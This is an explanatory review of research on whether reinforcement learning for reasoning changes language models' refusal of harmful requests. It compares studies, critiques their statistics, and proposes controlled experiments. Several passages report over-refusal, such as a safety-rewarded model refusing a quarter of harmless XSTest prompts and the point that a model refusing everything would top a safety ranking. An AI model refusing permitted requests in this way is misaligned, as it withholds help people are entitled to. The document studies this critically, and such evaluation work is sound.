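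The same paper criticises a much larger study for ignoring over-refusal. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models on five harmful-request benchmarks, with and without attacks meant to steer their reasoning. The three safest were all reasoning models (Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and two versions of GPT-OSS), which the study attributes to reasoning and self-reflection. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* objects that a model refusing everything would have come first.

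The objection is reasonable, and Li and colleagues could have answered it fairly easily. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts, but the published measure counts only unsafe responses to unsafe prompts. The judge, Qwen3Guard, also labels whether each response is a refusal, but Li and colleagues didn't use that label. Still, the critics haven't shown that the top three models over-refuse, because they didn't test any of them. They did test Gemma 3 27B, an instruct model in the study's top five, and it refused only 1% of OR-Bench requests.

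The study's results are also less favourable to reasoning than the ranking suggests. The ranking uses each model's worst result across the attacks, and thinking helped most against attacks that supplied the beginning of a compliant response. Without those attacks, thinking raised the average unsafe rate of four hybrid models on SORRY-Bench from 9.3% to 16.3% when harmful traces were counted, and to 10.8% when only answers were.

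### RL can push the threshold either way

When a reward favours safe responses, RL can make a model refuse more of everything. Chen and colleagues trained the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary GRPO and a safety reward. Its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 52.3% to 18.8%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. Their method, which adds examples of safe responses and treats harmless prompts separately, reduced the HarmBench rate to 20.9% and left over-refusal at 0.4%. Whether RL increases over-refusal therefore depends on the training recipe.

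*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports the effects of SFT and RL separately. SFT made the model refuse much less and slightly improved its safety. RL then increased refusals and made the model safer but somewhat less helpful. An evaluator who compared only the original and final models would have missed these opposite effects on refusals.

Rewards for correct answers might raise the model's threshold for refusing. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, so training favors answering every question. Harmful requests don't appear in that training, but the tendency to answer could carry over to them.

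### Fewer unanswered factual questions

Tu and colleagues looked for such a habit in factual questions by counting those for which a model gave no answer that their software could extract. The totals differ between families, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Family | Instruct model | Distilled model (SFT) | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
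| DeepSeek | 480 (V3) | none tested | 81 (R1) |

The RL-trained models leave far fewer questions unanswered than the instruct models, but the distilled models show nearly all of that drop without any RL of their own. The starting checkpoints of the two RL-trained Qwen models, RL-Reasoning-14B and RL-Reasoning-32B, are unconfirmed. If the 32B model began from the distilled one, SFT reduced the number of unanswered questions by 2,416 and RL reduced it by 13. If it began from the instruct model, RL may have caused a large drop, though SFT alone can evidently do the same. The DeepSeek row doesn't isolate the effect of RL either, because R1 and the V3 instruct model share a base model but R1's training included SFT as well as RL.

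In the 32B family, accuracy on the questions that all the models attempted stayed at about 17%, so it looks like their threshold for answering changed but their knowledge didn't. By the same measure, R1 improved on V3, from 27.5% to 34.6%, so more than the threshold changed between those two models.

A missing answer can also result from a formatting failure, which probably explains many of the "refused" ethics questions in the audit by Kini and colleagues. A model that attempts more trivia questions won't necessarily answer more harmful requests. R1 left far fewer factual questions unanswered than V3 but refused more HarmBench requests.

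## Which study designs isolate the effect of RL itself?

Comparisons between released models often can't separate the effects of RL and SFT. Tu and colleagues' counts of unanswered factual questions have this problem. Researchers who do the RL run themselves know the starting checkpoint, training data and reward, and can train other copies of the same checkpoint as controls.

### From unrelated models to controlled runs

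The table lists designs from weakest to strongest. Each row assumes that the researchers evaluate all the models with the same procedure.

| Design | What it rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated released models | Very little | Size, pretraining, refusal training, distillation, RL |
| Released models from one family | Some differences in size and pretraining | Separate post-training, often with different SFT data |
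| Consecutive released stages | Everything that happened before the RL stage | Other rewards used in the same stage, chance in a single run |
| The researchers' own RL run from a fixed checkpoint | Unknown data and rewards as well | Chance in training, side effects of any further training |
| Several such runs, plus control runs | Most chance in training, and whatever the controls share with the RL run | Features of that particular starting checkpoint |

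Latif and colleagues' audit of nine models includes an example of the weakest design. On AILuminate, three small instruct models had unsafe rates of 10.8% to 21.8%, while two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters had rates of 54.5% (VibeThinker-1.5B) and 55.2% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B). This gap doesn't show that reasoning RL made the models less safe, because the distilled model learned to reason through SFT, which can apparently produce the same gap without an RL run.

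### The stages of Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, which lets researchers compare consecutive stages. Latif and colleagues tested these checkpoints on 436 SORRY-Bench requests (a loading error removed four) and 1,200 AILuminate requests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

| Unsafe rate (%) | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
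|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| After DPO | 5.3 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| After RL | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

The final Think model is less safe than the final Instruct model by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval for the paired difference: 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.5 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). RL is a poor explanation for this gap, because both branches end with an RL stage and the gap was larger before it. On SORRY-Bench, the gap was 5.9 points after SFT, 6.9 after DPO and 3.7 after RL. On AILuminate, it was 9.0, 9.3 and 5.5 points after the same stages.

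DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches on both benchmarks. The RL stage then lowered the Think model's rate by 4.6 points on SORRY-Bench and 2.9 on AILuminate. If we treat the responses as independent, the margins of error are about 4.0 and 3.0 points, so the first fall is just outside its margin and the second just inside. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the fall was larger, from 46.3% to 34.6%. In the Instruct branch, the RL stage lowered the rate by 1.4 points on SORRY-Bench and raised it by 0.9 on AILuminate, and chance could easily explain both changes. When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same settings, it scored 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench.

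These results are evidence against the claim that RL made Olmo 3 Think less safe, but they don't show that rewarding correct answers made it safer. Its RL stage also rewarded responses to prompts without a checkable answer, and those rewards may have caused the fall. We also can't attribute the gap after SFT to reasoning itself, because the two branches used different training data and objectives.

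The RL-Zero models remove SFT from the comparison, since all five versions started from the same base model.

| Olmo 3 model | SORRY-Bench (%) | AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| RL-Zero, Mix | 20.2 | 25.8 |
| RL-Zero, Code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| RL-Zero, Math | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| RL-Zero, General | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |

The base model received its requests as raw text, so differences from it are unreliable. The math version's unsafe rate is lower than the base model's on SORRY-Bench but higher on AILuminate. Differences among the five RL-Zero versions are less affected by this problem because all of them used chat templates and the same limit on response length. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench span 45 points, so the effect of RL evidently depends heavily on the training prompts and rewards. The prompts and rewards changed together,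 so we can't tell which mattered more. The instruction-following version's low rate may be due to refusals or to weak answers, which the unsafe rate doesn't distinguish.

### Six RL runs by Cho and colleagues

Cho and colleagues (November 2025) make the strongest published case that reasoning RL leaves safety intact. They compared six RLVR models, three downloaded and three they trained themselves, with their starting checkpoints. They also compared two SFT models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

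Cho and colleagues gave each model 1,418 harmful requests from five sets, 1,000 of them from BeaverTails. They used the same minimal template as in their own RL runs, so they tested the models from those runs in the format where a side effect of training would most likely appear. The HarmBench classifier produced the yes-or-no verdicts, and a regressor produced the harm scores from 0 to 4.

Cho and colleagues paired the responses by request and pooled the results. The unsafe rate measured by the classifier fell 3.2 points after RLVR and rose 24.8 points after SFT. The regressor's average score fell 0.02 after RLVR and rose 0.83 after SFT. They conclude that RLVR has a negligible effect on safety, while SFT reliably makes models more harmful.

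The pooled figure for RLVR combines runs with very different results. The paper gives separate results for each model and request set. The rates below come from these results, with every request weighted equally, and the changes are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Starting checkpoint | RL run | Unsafe rate before → after | Change (points) | Change in harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | SimpleRL-Zoo, math | 26.0% → 28.6% | +2.6 | −0.06 |
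| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | SimpleRL-Zoo, math | 59.8% → 51.0% | −8.8 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Own run, REINFORCE++, math | 59.8% → 39.4% | −20.4 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CodeR1, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | +0.6 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Own run, GRPO, math | 14.5% → 16.9% | +2.3 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Own run, GRPO, math | 9.8% → 13.8% | +4.0 | +0.19 |

The pooled change in the unsafe rate is negative only because of the two runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four runs all raised the rate, by 2.4 points on average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model specialised in math, and it gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests before RL, so it already refused few of them. Its apparent gain in safety is also doubtful, because in one run the classifier's unsafe rate fell by 20 points while the regressor's score fell by only 0.09 on a 4-point scale. The classifier's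 instructions exclude vague and very short answers from the unsafe category, so RL may have made the model's answers shorter or less clear without making it refuse more.

The paper also gives two different starting models for the run with the 20-point fall. Its list of models gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its table of reasoning scores places the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The pooled figure of −3.2 fits only the math model. So does the GSM8K accuracy, which was 66.2% after the run, compared with 65.6% for the math model and 91.4% for the instruct model. Recording the starting model correctly matters because, measured against the instruct model, the same run would appear to have raised the unsafe rate by 24.9 points.

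The three runs that started from instruct models are more relevant to whether RL erodes refusals. They raised the unsafe rate by 2.3 points on average, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points if the responses are independent. The clearest increase was in the 32B model on BeaverTails, from 9.9% to 15.7%. Both judges found more harm there, and the rise is too large to be a chance result among the 30 combinations of run and request set, though it could still be specific to that training run.

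The two judges give different results for CodeR1. The regressor's score on BeaverTails fell from 1.45 to 1.20, while the classifier's rate went from 14.3% to 14.9%. A paper that used only the regressor could report that RL on code had made the model safer, whereas the classifier alone would show no change.

The comparison between RLVR and SFT is closest for the 32B models, which all began from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The unsafe rate rose by 4.0 points after RL, 15.2 after the SFT that produced OpenThinker and 34.3 after the SFT that produced s1.1. But RL raised MATH500 accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the two SFT models reached 93.2% and 91.6%. The 7B model that Cho and colleagues trained with GRPO lost a point on both GSM8K and MATH500, though it solved more AIME 2024 problems, a test with only 30. Training that barely changes a model will have little effect on its safety, so these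 results don't show that RL does less damage than SFT for the same gain in reasoning.

### Why a high p-value doesn't show that safety was preserved

Cho and colleagues support their conclusion with one-sided tests of the null hypothesis that RLVR had not changed the harm measures against the alternative that it had increased them. The p-values were 0.971 for the harm score and 1.000 for the unsafe rate. These tests give no evidence of a pooled increase, but such a result can have several causes, including too few requests.

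Suppose an RL run raises a model's true rate of unsafe responses from 10% to 13%, and researchers test it on 100 requests before and after the run. If the responses were independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the increase only about 16% of the time. The other 84% of such studies would find no significant increase, even though the model had become less safe.

Six runs with 1,418 requests each are a large enough sample for the pooled result. The 95% interval for the pooled change in the unsafe rate is narrow, at −4.1 to −2.3 points, which is good evidence that the average over these six runs didn't rise. The interval also excludes zero, so the paper's phrase "essentially unchanged" doesn't describe the result well.

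However, the published interval describes only those six models. To generalise to other RL runs, we should treat each run as one observation. The six changes range from −20.4 to +4.0 points, and their mean has a 95% interval of about −13 to +7. This calculation is rough, since some runs share a starting model and the six weren't chosen at random. But it shows that the published interval is too narrow to support a general claim that RLVR preserves safety.

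### What the theorem leaves out

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They imagine that a model first picks a "token path" r, a general pattern for its response, and then writes the response. For a prompt x, let g(r) be the probability that path r earns the reward. The policy that maximizes the RLVR objective is then

π\*(r | x) = π_ref(r | x) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore shifts probability toward paths that succeed. If a harmful request earns no reward on any path, g(r) is always 0, the exponential is always 1, and the response is exactly as safe as before. More generally, the change in safety on a prompt is

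Cov(s, w) / E[w], with w = exp(g(r)/β)

where s is the probability that a path is safe, and both terms are calculated under the reference model. If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

The formulas follow from the assumptions, but the proof finds the best output distribution for each prompt separately. It assumes that a model could change its answers to algebra problems without affecting its answers to anything else. Real models use the same weights for both. After a small training step of size η, the change in the probability of refusing a harmful request x is roughly

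η · ∇P(refuse | x) · G

where G is the gradient of the objective on the math problems, and the dot between the two gradients is an inner product. The change is zero only if the two gradients are orthogonal, meaning that the direction that improves the math has no effect on refusals. Nothing in the theorem implies that they are. Whether RL on math erodes refusals depends on exactly this kind of generalisation, so it has to be measured.

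The paper's worst-case bound doesn't help much. It limits the change in safety on a prompt to the square root of the χ² divergence, a measure of how far the trained distribution is from the reference. Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 or 0.001, so small that the optimal policy would put essentially all its probability on successful paths. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, and each path either always succeeds or always fails, the bound is √(1/p − 1). For p = 0.8, it allows safety to change by 50 percentage points. At p = 0.5 or below, the bound is at least 100 points and rules out nothing. Early stopping would keep a real model closer to the reference model, but the theorem covers only the optimal policy.

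### Training on greatest common divisors

Refusals fell after RL on a task unrelated to safety in a July 2026 experiment. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with an early checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained on about 49 billion tokens. They continued pretraining copies of it for another 500 million tokens, each on a different kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary educational web pages, and another on safety text, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts.

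Both branches then received the same SFT, which included examples of refusal. Afterwards, they refused harmful requests about equally often (89.5% for the web branch and 88.2% for the safety branch). The researchers then trained both with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, and a KL penalty kept each model close to its SFT checkpoint. They repeated the runs with three seeds and tested a second task, Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

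| Mean of three seeds (± standard deviation) | Web branch | Safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on divisors after RL (%) | 59.4 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.5 |
| Refusals lost (points) | 16.9 ± 2.8 | 6.1 ± 3.3 |
| Accuracy on Countdown after RL (%) | 40.0 ± 0.8 | 39.8 ± 1.2 |
| Refusals lost (points) | 18.2 ± 1.6 | 10.5 ± 2.4 |

This is the best-controlled evidence here that RL with a checked answer can reduce refusals, because the researchers compared each model with its own starting checkpoint and repeated the training. With only three seeds, the 95% interval for the web branch's loss on divisors is wide, at about 10 to 24 points. The safety branch's interval on divisors includes zero, but both branches' intervals on Countdown exclude it.

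The experiment also shows that two checkpoints can score similarly on refusal, capability and instruction following but respond differently to the same RL. After training on divisors, the safety branch lost 10.8 points less than the web branch, a difference that was consistent across seeds. Even a carefully measured effect of RL from one checkpoint may therefore not apply to another checkpoint with the same unsafe rate.

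But the refusal measure covers only harmful requests, because it averages AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe prompts of XSTest. Lu and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for the GRPO runs, so the models may have refused fewer harmless requests too. That would fit the results for DPO, where the safety branch kept more of its refusals but also refused more harmless requests.

Lu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases appeared in its first 300 characters. If training on divisors taught a model to answer everything with a number, this phrase match would record fewer refusals, even though the answers gave no harmful help. They checked the phrase match against WildGuard, a trained classifier, only on responses from SFT and DPO checkpoints, where the two agreed 97% to 99% of the time. For the DPO models, WildGuard's ratings showed at most a weak difference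 between the branches in how harmful their answers were. The results are therefore good evidence of fewer refusals but weak evidence of more harmful answers.

Fully trained models may also lose less of their refusal behavior. Lu and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment on a checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens. After DPO, the web branch still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests and 84.7% of unsafe XSTest prompts, and the safety branch no longer had an advantage. They did not run GRPO from that checkpoint.

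### Control runs

If a carefully measured RL run raises the unsafe rate by 5 points, the cause could be the reward for correct answers or the extra training on a narrow subject in one template. Any training of that kind might weaken refusals. Researchers can separate these explanations by training other copies of the starting checkpoint differently.

One control is SFT on the same problems. If the solutions come from a stronger model, comparing this control with the RL run shows whether RL does less damage than distillation. If they are the model's own correct solutions, the comparison is closer to a test of RL itself, because both runs reinforce text the model wrote.

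Another control keeps the RL algorithm but replaces the reward. A random reward marks each answer right or wrong by a coin toss, and a format-only reward scores whether the answer is in the required place, regardless of whether it is correct. Suppose the starting checkpoint has an unsafe rate of 10%, RL with the real reward raises it to 15%, and RL with a random reward raises it to 14%. Only 1 of the 5 points would then come from rewarding correct answers. The model would still be less safe after RL, but a better math reward wouldn't fix it.

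Debate over random rewards began after *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found little benefit or some harm for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

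Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards improves benchmark scores. A reward assigned by coin toss favours no answer on average, so the gain must come from something else. One explanation is clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability and may strengthen habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's output is (its entropy). Another explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%.

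Training on random rewards can still change a model's behaviour, so a random-reward run is not a neutral control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour which some random updates then reinforce. Random updates could reinforce a tendency to comply or refuse in the same way. Researchers should compare the random-reward run with both the starting checkpoint and the real RL run, and repeat the random-reward run with several seeds.

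All of these results are about accuracy. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues included a random-reward run, so their experiments can't separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from the other effects of an RL run. A random-reward control would be especially useful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because both large falls in the unsafe rate occurred in that model. If random rewards also lowered its unsafe rate, little of the apparent gain in safety would come from learning to reason.

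Comparisons between training methods also need to match how much the model learned or changed. One way is to save checkpoints throughout each run and compare those with the same gain in accuracy, as long as both methods can reach it. Researchers have to measure accuracy with equal numbers of attempts, because Tu and colleagues found that several published gains from RLVR shrank or disappeared under matched conditions. Another way is to compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the starting model, which should be measured on the training problems and not on harmful requests. Matching on harmful requests would select checkpoints whose responses to them had changed equally, which could remove the effect under study.

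### Paired requests and equivalence margins

A paired analysis compares the two checkpoints' labels request by request. Let b be the share of requests whose label changes from safe to harmful after RL, and c the share that changes the other way. The change in the unsafe rate is b − c, with a standard error of

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

If 8% of labels change and the true difference is near zero, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.08/n). A margin of 2 percentage points requires about 770 requests, compared with about 1,730 for an unpaired comparison at a 10% unsafe rate. When Latif and colleagues switched thinking on in Qwen3-8B, about 12% of labels changed, and at that rate the same margin would require about 1,150 requests.

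To show that RL preserved safety, researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they choose an equivalence margin, the largest change they would regard as unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true change is at least that large in either direction, and they reject it only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. A small or noisy study produces a wide interval and fails this test, whereas in an ordinary test the same noise makes it easier to report no significant loss.

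The 770 requests are too few for an equivalence test. If 8% of labels change and the equivalence margin is 2 points, a run that had no effect would pass only about 25% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,700 requests. If the claim is only that RL didn't raise the unsafe rate by 2 points or more, a one-sided test is enough, and it would reach 80% with about 1,240 requests. SORRY-Bench and AILuminate together have 1,640, which is enough for the one-sided test.

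The right margin depends on the starting rate of harmful answers. A margin of 2 percentage points would let the rate rise by a fifth in a model that starts at 10% of requests, but triple in a model that starts at 1%.

Testing on more requests doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 2.8 points across seeds, as it did for the web branch trained on divisors, the average over three runs has a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about ten runs, which is feasible for a 1B model but hard for larger ones. Cho and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs for each 7B run and 64 for the 32B run. A single large run can still support a precise claim about the resulting checkpoint, but it can't show that the result is a property of the RL recipe.

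### A protocol for measuring the effect of RL

A study could combine these checks as follows.

1. Start from an instruct model with a known, high refusal rate, and publish the exact checkpoint, the training data and the reward.
2. Before training, choose the benchmarks, the main score and the equivalence margin. For a starting rate near 10%, a 2-point margin and 1,700 harmful requests would be reasonable, with more requests if a pilot test shows that over 8% of labels change.
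3. Train at least three copies with the real reward and different seeds. Train as many with a random or format-only reward, and as many with SFT on the same problems. Save checkpoints along the way so that the methods can be compared at equal accuracy.
4. Test every model in both the old and the new template, with the same sampling settings and a length limit that nearly all responses stay within. Sample several responses to each request. When Latif and colleagues tested the same checkpoints twice on 200 requests with one response each, the difference between their GRPO-trained model and its start was +3.0 points the first time and −5.5 the second.
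5. Score final answers and reasoning traces separately, use the answers for the main test, and report how many responses reach an answer.
6. Include harmless requests that look harmful, and report both refusal rates.
7. Have people label a blind sample of responses from each checkpoint, including responses that the judge passed as safe, and estimate the judge's errors separately for each.
8. Report the paired change for every run, benchmark and template before any average, and publish the label for each response.

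Three seeds for each kind of training run give ten models, including the starting model. Testing them in two templates on 1,700 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests takes 54,000 responses per round of sampling. A small laboratory could afford this for models of a few billion parameters, where most of the cost would be the nine training runs and the human labels. With less money, it would make sense to drop the SFT runs first, since they show whether another method does more damage but are not needed to measure the RL contrast.
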